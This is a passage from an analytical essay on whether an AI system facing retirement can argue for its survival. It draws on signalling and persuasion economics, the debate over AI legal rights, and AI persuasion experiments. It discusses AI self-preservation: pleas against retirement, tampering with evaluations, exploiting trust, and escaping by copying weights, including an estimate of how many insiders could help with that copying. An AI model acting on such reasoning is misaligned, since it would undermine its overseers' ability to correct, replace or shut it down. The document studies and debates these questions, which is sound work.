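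Mercier's examples show that even enemies can trust each other's signals when those signals are hard to fake. Some gazelles jump on the spot when wild dogs approach. A sick or injured gazelle could not do this, so the dogs can take the jumping as a reliable sign that the gazelle would outrun them. A foetus and its mother share far more interests, but the foetus has no reliable way to signal how much food it needs. Each produces large amounts of hormones to counteract the other's, and no information gets through. An AI system's plea to stay in service is more like the hormones than the jumping, since a system that ought to be retired could make the same plea.

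Mercier says people are stubborn mainly when strangers bombard them with messages and give them no chance to argue back, and that they are mostly rational in conversation with friends and colleagues. Chatbots let people argue back, so his account suggests that chatbots should persuade better than advertisements or speeches, at least when they have a good case. He also warns against taking what people say they believe at face value. An employee with real evidence of a conspiracy at work will probably keep quiet out of fear, while people who accuse the CIA of organising the 9/11 attacks say so in public without expecting the CIA to kill them. Users might likewise tell a chatbot that its retirement is an outrage and do nothing about it.

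### Rivals and promises

Others can answer an AI system's arguments. The company can explain why the old system costs too much to run, a competitor can advertise a better one, and users can ask another chatbot for a second opinion.

Rival speakers can force each other to be honest. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, describes a decision-maker who consults two informed advisers and has one reasonable option that both would hate. The decision-maker follows their reports if they agree and chooses the hated option if they don't, so neither adviser can gain by lying alone. A company could ask the old system and its proposed replacement the same questions, and buy from a competitor if their answers differed. Wolitzky says it is not necessarily realistic to assume that such an option exists. The method would also fail if the company consulted two copies of one model, which would have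 the same reason to lie and might well tell the same lie.

Because an AI system cannot sue, it also cannot enforce a bargain. A manager could promise to keep the system running longer in return for six months of especially good work, then take the work and retire the system anyway. The manager would also have no legal claim against the system if it accepted the extension and then put in less effort. The system could threaten to work badly, but the company could retrain it. The two sides can only talk to each other, and economists have studied how much talk can achieve.

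### How much cheap talk can convey

Cheap talk consists of messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and the receiver cannot check. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much such messages can convey when a well-informed sender and the person who has to act want somewhat different things. The paper is not about AI, so applying its model to the system facing retirement is only an illustration.

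Suppose the company can extend the system's service by 0 to 100 weeks. The system has learned from its users which extension would be best for the company, but the company knows only that every length is equally likely to be best. Let x be the best extension and a the extension the company chooses, both written as fractions of 100 weeks. The company's loss is (a − x)², so it does best by choosing x, and large mistakes are far worse for it than small ones. The system's loss is (a − x − b)². Both prefer a longer extension when customers need one, but the system's preferred extension is always longer by b. If this bias is 0.1, the difference is ten weeks.

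The system cannot communicate x exactly. If the company believed the system's reports, the system would add ten weeks to them. If the company expected that and subtracted ten weeks, the system would add twenty. Vague messages are more stable, because a system that can say only "short" or "long" cannot exaggerate slightly.

In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, the range from 0 to 1 divides into intervals. The system reveals only which interval x lies in, and the company chooses the middle of it. At the boundary between two intervals, the system must be indifferent between the two extensions it could get. Its own favourite, the boundary plus b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints. As Wolitzky shows, if the boundaries are x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, this condition simplifies to:

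xₙ₊₁ = 2xₙ − xₙ₋₁ + 4b

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one before it. If the first has length L, then N intervals have a total length of NL + 2N(N − 1)b, and this must equal 1. Since L has to be greater than zero, N different messages are possible only if:

2N(N − 1)b < 1

A bias of 0.01 allows seven messages, a bias of 0.05 allows three, and a bias of 0.1 allows only two, "less than 30 weeks" and "more than 30 weeks". The company grants 15 weeks in response to the first and 65 in response to the second. *Signaling Games for Log-Concave Distributions* (2020) restates the theorem that once the bias reaches 1/4, the only equilibrium conveys no information. The company then grants 50 weeks whatever the system says.

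Even when the system can convey some information, it does not get more time on average. In the two-message case, the company grants 15 weeks 30% of the time and 65 weeks 70% of the time. The average is 50 weeks, the same as if the system had said nothing, because a company that knows the system's bias corrects for it completely. Both sides are still better off, because the extension fits the customers' needs more closely.

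Cheap talk works even less well for a system that wants to stay in service for as long as possible, whatever its customers need. *Signaling Games* (2007) explains that talk conveys nothing if every type of sender wants the receiver to do the same thing. If job applicants could raise their wages by calling themselves talented, all of them would, and employers would learn nothing from the claim. Similarly, the company learns nothing from a system that would plead for the full 100 weeks in every case.

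Such a system might still be credible when it compares two things. Wolitzky gives the example, from work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, of a seller with two goods and a customer who will buy at most one. The seller earns the same from either good, so it has no reason to lie about which one suits the customer better. With values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, naming the better good raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. An AI system could tell the company that it is better at customer support than at programming, and so improve its chance of being kept in one of the two jobs. Wolitzky is not sure how robust the result is, because a sender with even a slight preference between the options might lie to get the one it prefers.

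### What a system could gain by committing to a test

A speaker can do much better if it commits in advance to how it will gather and report evidence. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor trying to persuade a judge. The judge believes there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty and convicts if the chance is at least 50%, so without further evidence she acquits. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate, but the law requires him to report the full result. He cannot pay the judge or change what she gains from each verdict, so in this respect he has no more resources than an AI system.

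The same numbers can illustrate the retirement case, which again goes beyond what the paper covers. Suppose the company believes there is a 30% chance that the system is worth keeping, and will keep it if the chance is at least 50%. Imagine 100 such systems, 30 of them worth keeping. A perfect test would pass those 30. The best test from the system's point of view also passes 3/7 of the others:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
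|---|---|---|---|
| Worth keeping | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Not worth keeping | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Half of the systems that pass are worth keeping, so after a pass the company raises its estimate to exactly 50% and keeps the system. The chance of approval rises from 0 to 60%, even though the company knows that the system chose the test to get this result.

The company gains nothing from the test. It makes the right decision for 70 of the 100 systems, keeping the 30 good ones and retiring 40 of the 70 bad ones. If it had retired all of them without testing, it would also have been right 70 times. A perfect test would make it right every time, so a company that can design its own test has no reason to use this one. The system gets its 60% chance of being kept only if it controls the test, and AI systems do not usually choose how their owners evaluate them.

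Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication would do better for the speaker. In this example, the highest possible chance of persuading the listener to act is her initial belief divided by the belief she needs in order to act, or 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. A rational listener's beliefs after hearing the evidence must average out to her initial belief, so evidence that raises her belief in some cases must lower it in others.

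This limit supports the sceptics' point about self-interest. An employee who could lose her job by helping the system might want to be 90% sure that it was right. If she starts at 30%, even the best possible persuader will convince her only a third of the time, and if she starts at 3%, only one time in thirty.

Kamenica and Gentzkow mention that speakers can commit to honest reporting through legal duties, contracts, reputation, preregistered clinical trials, and demonstrations such as a trial version of a program. An AI system has no legal duties and cannot sign a contract. It could still offer demonstrations or build a reputation, or a human intermediary could make the commitment for it, as when a university laboratory publishes the design of a test before running it. Tadepalli's *Bayesian persuasion* also relates the model to persuasive AI.

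*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* examines partial commitment, where a report may be honest or may be whatever the sender wanted, and the receiver cannot tell which. Suppose the AI system may have tampered with its test so that it always passes. If the chance of tampering is below 3/7, or about 43%, a stricter honest version of the test can compensate, and the system still gets its 60% approval rate. If the chance is higher, more than 30 of the 70 bad systems pass because of tampering alone. A pass then leaves the company less than 50% confident that the system is good, even if the test is otherwise perfect, so approval falls to zero.

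### Credibility in place of property

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) presents models in which one person must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. In these models, only actions can show that someone is reliable, and people become credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information or by performing useful services. Sobel uses the models to explain how reputation can sustain long-term arrangements without binding contracts, and when someone gains by exploiting their reputation.

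Credibility can therefore substitute for property. Landlords ask for a deposit because tenants who could lose it are more likely to look after the flat. An AI system has no money for a deposit, but it can have a record of good advice, which lying would ruin. If it cares about its future influence, people have some reason to believe its promises even though they cannot sue it.

A good record is convincing only if an untrustworthy system would have struggled to produce it. Suppose a user thinks a system is equally likely to be honest or self-serving, and that a self-serving one would mislead her one time in ten. If she checks 20 answers and all are accurate, she should be about 89% confident that the system is honest. But if a self-serving system would behave perfectly until the stakes were high, her confidence should stay at 50% after those 20 answers.

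An AI system has an especially strong incentive to exploit people's trust when it is about to be retired, because it has little future influence to lose if they catch it lying. Careful listeners should therefore trust it least when it pleads for its survival. They might trust it more if the company planned to keep its weights and could bring it back, or if the system cared about its successors' reputation.

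Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022), in *A reputation for honesty*, analyse a patient player who meets a series of short-term partners and announces its intended action each time. A chatbot also deals with one user after another, but its conversations are private, so new users can't easily learn how it treated earlier ones. They have to rely on reviews, published tests and news stories.

Credibility is less useful than money in other ways. A system cannot pay a lawyer with it, and people can withdraw it at any time. Copies of a model share one reputation, so one user who exposes a lie can damage it for every copy. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, expects people to trust models less if made-up facts contaminate their answers, and criticises pessimists for assuming that trust would survive as reliability declined. The company can also affect the model's reputation by retraining it or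 telling the public it has become unreliable.

### Proofs, imperfect listeners and small numbers of allies

AI systems can say many things that are not cheap talk. People can check a mathematical proof or run a program without trusting whoever wrote it. In Mercier's experience, people who are sure of a wrong answer to a logic puzzle change their minds quite easily when someone shows them why it is wrong. If the system facing retirement reports a serious fault in its replacement, engineers can try to reproduce it, so the system's motive for looking hardly matters.

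But the system needs people to believe some things that no program can verify, such as that retiring it would be wrong. It can show that it is useful by proving a theorem, but the company can then publish the theorem and ask the next model for another. Work that people can check helps the system most by making them more willing to believe its other claims.

Useful service is also the best answer to Simon's point about attention. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception in language models, warns that people who treat these systems as assistants, colleagues or romantic partners might come to trust them, seek their advice and defer to them. These people already listen to the system, and they can also give it some of the bargaining power it lacks, since a company that retires it may lose them as customers.

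Real listeners are less careful than those in the economic models, who know the speaker's bias and reason correctly about it. If the company in the cheap-talk example wrongly believed that the system had no bias, it would accept every exaggerated report and usually grant ten weeks too many. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) studied 770 people who talked to one of four leading models about divisive topics such as climate change. It found that the models could persuade only some of them, through trust in AI and emotional appeals, and that the models' arguments contained logical fallacies. Most people's resistance supports the sceptics, but those who did change their minds were not the ideal reasoners the economic models assume.

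An AI system with a very large audience might win a few committed supporters, but they would also have to be in the right jobs. Suppose that one user in a thousand would make a serious personal sacrifice to act on the system's plea, and that one in a hundred thousand has a job that would allow them to help. If the two are unrelated, both are true of one user in a hundred million, or ten people among a billion users. Those ten could matter a great deal if any one of them could copy the system's weights alone, but much less if the company required two employees to approve the copying. If each employee had a one in a thousand chance of giving in, independently of the other, the chance that both would do so is one in a million.

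## The dispute over whether denying AI systems rights makes them safer

An AI system that cannot get what it wants by talking may give up, or it may try something else, such as copying itself to computers its owner does not control. Some writers conclude that people would be safer if AI systems had certain legal rights, because the systems could then pursue their goals peacefully. Others think any right would help AI systems take control. The two sides therefore disagree about how worried to be when an AI system argues for its own rights.

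### A game in which both sides attack

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), by a law professor and a philosopher, makes the most detailed case for rights. It uses game theory to model how humans and AI systems would treat each other under different laws. The game has two players, "humans" and "AIs", each representing many actors. The AI systems are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals people do not want, and they can anticipate what people will do. They are also moderately powerful, so they might escape human control but would not be certain to win a fight. The game does not depend on whether they are conscious.

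Under current law, AI systems belong to companies. A company whose AI system shares 40% of the company's goals has a strong incentive to replace it with one that shares 80%, and the law will support the company. The old system can then achieve its own goals only if it resists. Because the police and the government would probably take the company's side, the system has a reason to disempower people in general, not just its owner.

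Each player can attack the other or ignore it. A human attack could be shutdown, retraining or total control, and an AI attack is anything that stops humans from pursuing their goals. Salib and Goldstein assume that each side would try to disempower the other permanently, since a surviving opponent could strike back. The AI systems' payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
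|---|---|---|
| AI systems attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI systems ignore | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI systems get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore them, the AI systems get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI systems do better by attacking either way, and the same is true for humans. Both therefore attack and end up with 2,000 between them, when they could have had 6,000 by ignoring each other. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

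The exact numbers do not matter, but their order depends on four assumptions about war: a successful attacker takes what the loser would have used, fighting destroys resources, attacking is better than defending, and a war with two attackers destroys the most. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games could describe the situation, and they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. Threatening the AI systems with punishment does not help, because a system that already expects to be shut down has nothing more to lose.

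The game counts both a routine software replacement and a war as an attack. If a company retires a system to save money, the system can only attack back or do nothing. Manipulating people might count as an attack, but the game has no move for an honest plea. If the system has a fair chance of persuading the company to delay, the game makes conflict look more likely than it is.

### Why protection from deletion is not enough

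One obvious right to offer would resemble the laws against cruelty to animals. Salib and Goldstein consider a right not to be needlessly turned off, deleted or reprogrammed. Humans could still exploit the systems by making them work almost entirely for human goals, and the systems could obey or attack:

| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
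| AI systems obey | 1,500 / 3,500 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

When humans exploit them, the AI systems now do better by obeying than by attacking, so peace is possible. But it depends on the exploitation, because the systems would gain by attacking if humans left them alone.

The peace is also fragile. If a successful attack on a passive opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans who exploit and AI systems that obey would have only that much to divide between them. The systems need more than 1,000 to prefer obeying to fighting, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting to ignoring. No division satisfies both, so no version of the right can keep the peace.

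AI systems would also have reason to doubt that the right would last. Any benefit it gives them is a loss to humans, so humans would be tempted to repeal it once the loss grew large. Humans could also keep the law but evade its purpose. For example, a company that may not delete its old system could give nearly all its computers to the new one, which Salib and Goldstein compare to starving the old one.

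### How contracts change the game

Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, all of which corporations already have. A contract not to go to war would be unenforceable, because the winner could destroy the courts. But courts can enforce small contracts. For example, an AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes.

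In their example, each side gains 3 from a completed trade. Without courts, a party that took the other's goods and gave nothing back would gain 5 and leave the other with 0, so neither would risk trading. Courts remove the temptation by penalising cheating. A successful attack would gain 5,000 but end trade, while 1,667 trades would gain each side 5,001.

The other rights support the contracts. Without property rights, a system could not keep its earnings, and if it could not sue, people could extort them from it. Humans would also need something to sell. A lawyer who prepares tax returns faster than her accountant may still hire him, because she earns more by spending the time on her clients. An AI system that is short of computer chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the job better. If it were short of energy, which humans need to live, it would have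 a strong incentive to seize the energy rather than trade with people.

There is some evidence that trade reduces violence among humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in these studies had broadly similar abilities, and they could not copy themselves or expect to become vastly more capable than their trading partners.

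Even with contracts, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking than by waiting. Salib and Goldstein think granting rights would help by showing AI systems that humans intend to cooperate.

Their model doesn't value later gains less than immediate ones. They say that adding this discounting would generally just require more trades, but this is too optimistic. If each trade is worth a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ). That exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. A player who trades once a day and discounts the future by more than about 20% a year would therefore prefer to attack, however long the trading could last. Bigger or more frequent trades would help, but a risk of being shut down has the same effect as impatience.

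Salib and Goldstein note that cooperation emerges in their model only if the number of trades is not fixed in advance. This is a serious problem for the system that faces retirement in six months, because it knows its last day. Contract rights would give it a lasting reason to stay peaceful only if it could use its earnings to keep running, which would require the company to let it take its weights elsewhere.

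### Peaceful means and a stake in the law

Matthew Barnett makes a simpler argument in *Consider granting AIs freedom*. If people can modify or shut down an AI system at any time, a system that does not share their values is in a desperate position. It might try to copy its weights to computers outside its owner's control, or to persuade people to give it more freedom, from permission for a specific action to the right to own property, make contracts and bring legal claims. An AI system with no peaceful way to achieve its goals has more reason to use harmful ones, so refusing every such request makes escape more attractive.

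Barnett's argument assumes that an AI system could get enough of what it wants by peaceful means, though it does not depend on exact payoffs. A contract might satisfy a system that wanted a server of its own, but it would not satisfy one that wanted all the world's servers.

Guive Assadi adds that owners have a stake in property law. A landowner who would like to take a neighbour's field still wants courts that prevent people from taking fields. An AI system with savings might leave human property alone because seizing it could weaken the rules that protect its own.

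Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to destroy humanity if anyone builds it, reject this reasoning in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superhuman AI systems could respect each other's property and still take ours, just as a farmer can take eggs from a hen without getting a reputation as a thief.

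Such systems might not need courts, because they might be able to inspect each other's minds for dishonesty or build a third system that both trusted to represent them. Humans could not join in, because we could not tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat us. Yudkowsky and Soares also think a single AI might dominate all the others, in which case it would have nobody to make agreements with.

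They compare human ownership in a world of superhuman AI to a city whose laws let mice own most of the property and make all the important decisions. They cannot say when or how the humans in this city would take over, but they are confident that the mice would end up with little or no real power.

The two sides are partly talking about different AI systems. Salib and Goldstein agree that rights would not restrain a system that could defeat humanity easily and at little risk to itself. But they think such a system would have to be extremely powerful, because it would need to win before humans could destroy things it valued, such as chip factories. Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about AI systems that think so fast that humans would seem like statues to them.

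How long AI systems stay moderately powerful therefore matters. Trade has time to pay off if this period lasts decades, but if it lasts only a year or two, property rights might make AI systems richer just before they stop needing human cooperation. Salib and Goldstein recognise this danger and suggest forbidding AI systems from improving their own abilities without human oversight. They would also deny AI systems the rights to reproduce and to keep their activities private.

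### The case against any personhood

Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that making today's leading AI systems legal persons would be unjustified and disastrous. They consider both existing kinds of person. To be a natural person, they argue, an AI system would need the kind of consciousness that can ground personhood. They do not rule out artificial consciousness, but think the architecture of current neural networks makes it unlikely. Even if current systems were conscious, they argue, their consciousness would not be of the right kind. The problem gets worse as AI systems come to work in swarms, because it is hard to say which part of a swarm would hold, for example, a right to life.

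An AI system could instead become a juristic person, as companies are. With this option, Hoel and Aguirre worry about machine corporations and about people losing control of AI. A company's human directors ordinarily exercise its rights to own property, hire staff and sue. If an AI system held these rights directly, it would no longer need a human to act for it at each step.

In *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, Hoel (2026) calls the rights of a person "superpowers". He expects a substantial push for AI personhood soon, from individuals, companies and AI systems themselves. If he is right, persuasion by AI systems will help create the danger.

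Hoel and Aguirre recommend avoiding the slippery slope to personhood, favouring AI that is not conscious, keeping natural persons in control, adopting registration, and making decisions readable. Building only non-conscious systems would remove one of the main moral arguments for AI rights, but a system could still plead for them, since it can claim to suffer whether or not it does. Readable decisions might help more here, because people could see whether a system had chosen an argument for its truth or for its effect on them.

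The slippery-slope worry has some basis in how law works. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, expects some form of AI personhood eventually, because law develops by analogy and lawyers could argue from the rights of corporations. Opponents have therefore tried to stop the process early, and some US states already deny AI systems personhood by statute. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, which Howells-Whitaker and Lazar quote, also opposes designing AI systems that would deserve personhood. A wide range of political and civil organisations have endorsed it.

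A separate objection to AI rights is about who takes the blame. On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV warned AI scientists that rights or legal personhood for AI systems could obscure human responsibility (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*). Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale fear that robot rights would shield the companies behind AI from legal accountability (*Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, 2024).

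Someone who follows a chatbot's dangerous advice can now try to sue the company that runs it. If the chatbot were a legal person, the company might argue that only the chatbot was liable, and the chatbot might own almost nothing. Salib and Goldstein see liability as an advantage of rights, because a fine can deter only a system that has something to lose. The two concerns are compatible, since a law could let people sue AI systems and still hold companies responsible for what they build.

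### Suspension and deletion

Several prominent people, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark, worry that rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous AI system. Heather Alexander and the philosopher Jonathan Simon reply in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) that the law would still permit a mandatory off-switch, even if some future AI systems were natural persons. They do not think current language models qualify, and they do not advocate building systems that would.

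Alexander and Simon's argument depends on the difference between an off-switch and a kill-switch. An off-switch suspends a system and saves its weights and current state, so it can be restarted where it stopped. A kill-switch destroys the system. They assume that an AI person would have a fundamental right to continued existence, similar to the human right to life. Using a kill-switch would violate this right, but using an off-switch would only restrict the system's liberty. Courts already allow governments to restrict human liberty for public safety through quarantine, involuntary hospitalization and pretrial detention.

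The restriction would have to follow due process, the procedures that protect people from arbitrary decisions. American courts decide how much procedure is necessary by weighing the person's interest, the risk of a mistake, the value of further safeguards and the government's interest. Suspending an AI system should be easier to justify than detaining a person because, as Alexander and Simon point out, a suspended system experiences nothing and does not age.

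They suggest that a trusted monitoring AI, which would not itself be a person, could suspend any AI person that showed signs of danger. A board of humans and AI persons would then decide whether to restart it. Since the suspended system could not speak, an agent it had chosen in advance would represent it. The board would review the case at regular intervals, because a permanent suspension would amount to deletion. At each review, the government might have to show that no new technique could make the system safe without damaging its autonomy. A system that had already caused serious harm would face a trial, with a higher burden of proof and deletion as a possible penalty.

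This is a good answer to the claim that rights and off-switches are legally incompatible, but it doesn't show that a system would let anyone use the switch. Alexander and Simon argue that a system guaranteed a restart loses less by being suspended, and so has less reason to resist. That seems right for a system whose goals can wait. But a system trying to influence an election next month would lose its chance even if the government restarted it intact a year later.

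The proposal also leaves out the systems that most concern Salib and Goldstein. Alexander and Simon suggest that an AI person should have a robust inclination to act morally and be able to keep promises. Systems that nobody could align would probably not qualify, so the law would not protect them from being switched off. Alexander and Simon accept that excluding such systems might make them more hostile.

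Retirement would be harder to justify than an emergency shutdown. If the system in the running example were a natural person, its owner could cite only the expense of keeping it in service, not public safety, as a reason to retire it. Storing its weights forever would not solve this problem, since Alexander and Simon treat permanent suspension as equivalent to deletion. A right to continued existence could therefore protect the system from much more than arbitrary shutdown, and AI companies would have a large financial reason to oppose such a right.

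### A safe outlet or an opening move

On Barnett's view, an AI system that campaigns for its rights has chosen one of its less dangerous options. People who agree should want honest campaigns to have some chance of success, because a system that learns that campaigning never works may try to escape instead. They could still punish manipulation. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would let them do so with fines, which only work on a system that owns property.

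Hoel and Aguirre consider the campaign for AI rights dangerous because it might succeed. If people granted rights willingly, as Caviola thinks they might, AI systems could legally gain control of money and organisations, and use both to win more.

It would be hard to tell from an AI system's plea which view was correct, because a system that only wanted to keep running and one that wanted to take over might both start by asking for a bank account.

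Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 modestly support the idea of giving AI systems an outlet, since the model turned to unethical methods when the scenario left it no ethical ones. But the tests do not show what a model would do if people heard its plea and refused it, and an outlet has to work in that case too.

Salib and Goldstein point out that a reasonably capable system without rights could still persuade people to help it, gain resources by making promises, or copy itself across the internet. Rights would make some of this help unnecessary and bring the rest into the open, where regulators could require disclosure. Whether granting rights is safer depends on whether regulators can keep up with what the systems do with their new resources.

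### A hearing without a vote

Companies cannot vote, but they have a great deal of political influence. They can hire lobbyists, and officials often listen to them. AI systems might have a similar position, with some rights but no vote. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can separate to solve particular problems. *Personhood for digital minds is good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends granting market rights and liability now and leaving votes for later. The idea also has support from Argentina's president, Javier Milei, who has proposed "non-human corporations", according to Brakel (2026) in *Should AIs be people too?*.

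Rights can be fairly secure without a vote. Salib and Goldstein note that American courts enforce the contracts of noncitizen immigrants and foreign corporations. The government could tax both so heavily that these rights became worthless, but it would then lose the benefits of trading with them. Salib and Goldstein make no strong prediction about whether AI systems should have political rights.

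Companies are a poor model for anyone who wants AI systems to have a voice but little power, because a company that lobbies a legislator can also build a factory in her district or pay for advertisements. Birhane and colleagues argue that corporate rights have given capital outsized influence over politics and law, at the expense of workers, consumers and voters. Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law could forbid AI systems to invest in political influence. This would stop a system from hiring a lobbyist, but a popular chatbot could still make its case to millions of users without spending anything.

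A narrower option is to give AI systems a hearing but no property. Before retiring a system, a company might have to give notice, let the system or its agent respond, disclose its evidence and explain its decision. The company could still retire the system afterward. Anthropic already does part of this voluntarily through its retirement interviews.

Such a hearing would go beyond ordinary talk because the system's agent could ask for test results if the company said that the replacement was safer, and have an independent expert check them. If the company's reasons were sound, the system would gain little, which is one reason a hearing appeals to people who worry about AI persuasion.

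A hearing might still be the first step on Hoel and Aguirre's slippery slope, since a lawyer could later ask why an AI system with a right to be heard has no right to appeal. Voluntary hearings would not create a legal precedent, but companies could stop holding them whenever they became inconvenient.

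## Whether success in persuasion experiments carries over to ordinary life

An AI system has to change people's minds before it can gain anything by talking, whether a delay in its retirement or a right to own property. Researchers usually measure persuasion by paying people to discuss a political issue with a chatbot and asking for their opinion before and after. In these experiments, the best models are now more persuasive than champion debaters. But when researchers let people use a chatbot for their own purposes and had it slip its arguments into the conversation, opinions hardly changed.

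The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has done much of the experimental work. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) covers two years of this work, including dozens of studies and over 80,000 participants. AISI concludes that AI systems can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations. Most people spend little time discussing policy this way, so the effect on ordinary life depends largely on how far the result extends to other settings.

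### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that AI is more persuasive than skilled human persuaders, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a human for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They were not told whether their partner was an AI or a human.

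The researchers did a lot to help the human side. They held a tournament for 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the top tenth to compete against AI. They recruited 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The best persuader in each group won £1,000, except among the randomly chosen people.

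The table shows how many points each group moved people, compared with a control group that chatted with ChatGPT about something other than politics.

| Human persuaders | Average shift in opinion | How much further AI moved people |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
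| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Of the participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the human groups in the first two experiments. The researchers also estimated each persuader's effect separately, in case the averages obscured a few exceptional humans. The most persuasive human, a coached debater, moved people 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 points for AI.

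In the coaching, 43 debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by one point, which could easily have been chance.

Slowing the AI down worked much better. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were.

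That last figure is a correlation across a small number of groups, but together with the slowing experiment, it suggests that AI is more persuasive mainly because it says more. Hinton has a different advantage in mind when he compares AI and humans to adults and three-year-olds, since adults don't persuade toddlers by citing more facts. The advantage of saying more disappears if people won't read long messages.

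### From opinions to actions

The fourth experiment tested whether AI could get people to donate money. Its 2,888 participants each received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

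*AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026) describes another experiment from AISI's review. Among 14,779 British adults, a conversation of about ten minutes raised the share who signed a real petition from about 21% to about 40%.

Signing a petition is a political act, and a petition could help an AI system facing retirement. But neither signing nor donating required much of the participants. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to tests that use small donations applies here too, since the participants were giving away money they had only just received. Skill at changing opinions may also be a poor guide to skill at getting help. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which an AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour could be uncorrelated, and in which information-heavy conversations were less effective at moving people to political action.

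Most of the effect on opinions wore off. The researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again in September 2026, a median of ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 replied. In this group, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later. An AI system that needed support on a particular day, such as the day of a vote, could hold its conversations shortly beforehand. It would have much more trouble keeping supporters through a years-long lawsuit.

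### Facts, true and false

In an earlier study of what makes conversational AI persuasive, AISI tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues with over 76,000 participants. Of the eight strategies it compared, telling the model to supply information worked best.

This advice may not hold for newer models. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used the same instruction and found no overall advantage over just telling a model to persuade. The instruction slightly helped Claude and Grok, but it cut GPT-5's effect from about 20 percentage points to 11. Another model then rated 4,790 of the conversations for their use of ten strategies. Suggesting an action outside the chat, such as calling a state representative, was associated with the largest changes of opinion, while sources and numbers made no detectable difference.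 The chatbots may have made such suggestions mostly to people who already seemed receptive, so the suggestions may not have caused the changes.

If factual claims do persuade people, they need not be true. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

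In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello and colleagues (2026) had a model discuss conspiracy theories with people who were unsure about them. The model was about as good at strengthening belief in a theory as at weakening it. But when the researchers told it to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting the theories.

An honesty requirement limits a persuader most when the facts are against it. A system that serves its users better than its replacement would could argue for staying in service without lying, but one that ought to be retired would have to invent advantages or leave out its faults. Omissions are harder to prevent than inventions, because a persuader can mislead listeners with carefully selected true claims.

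### Chatbots and campaign advertisements

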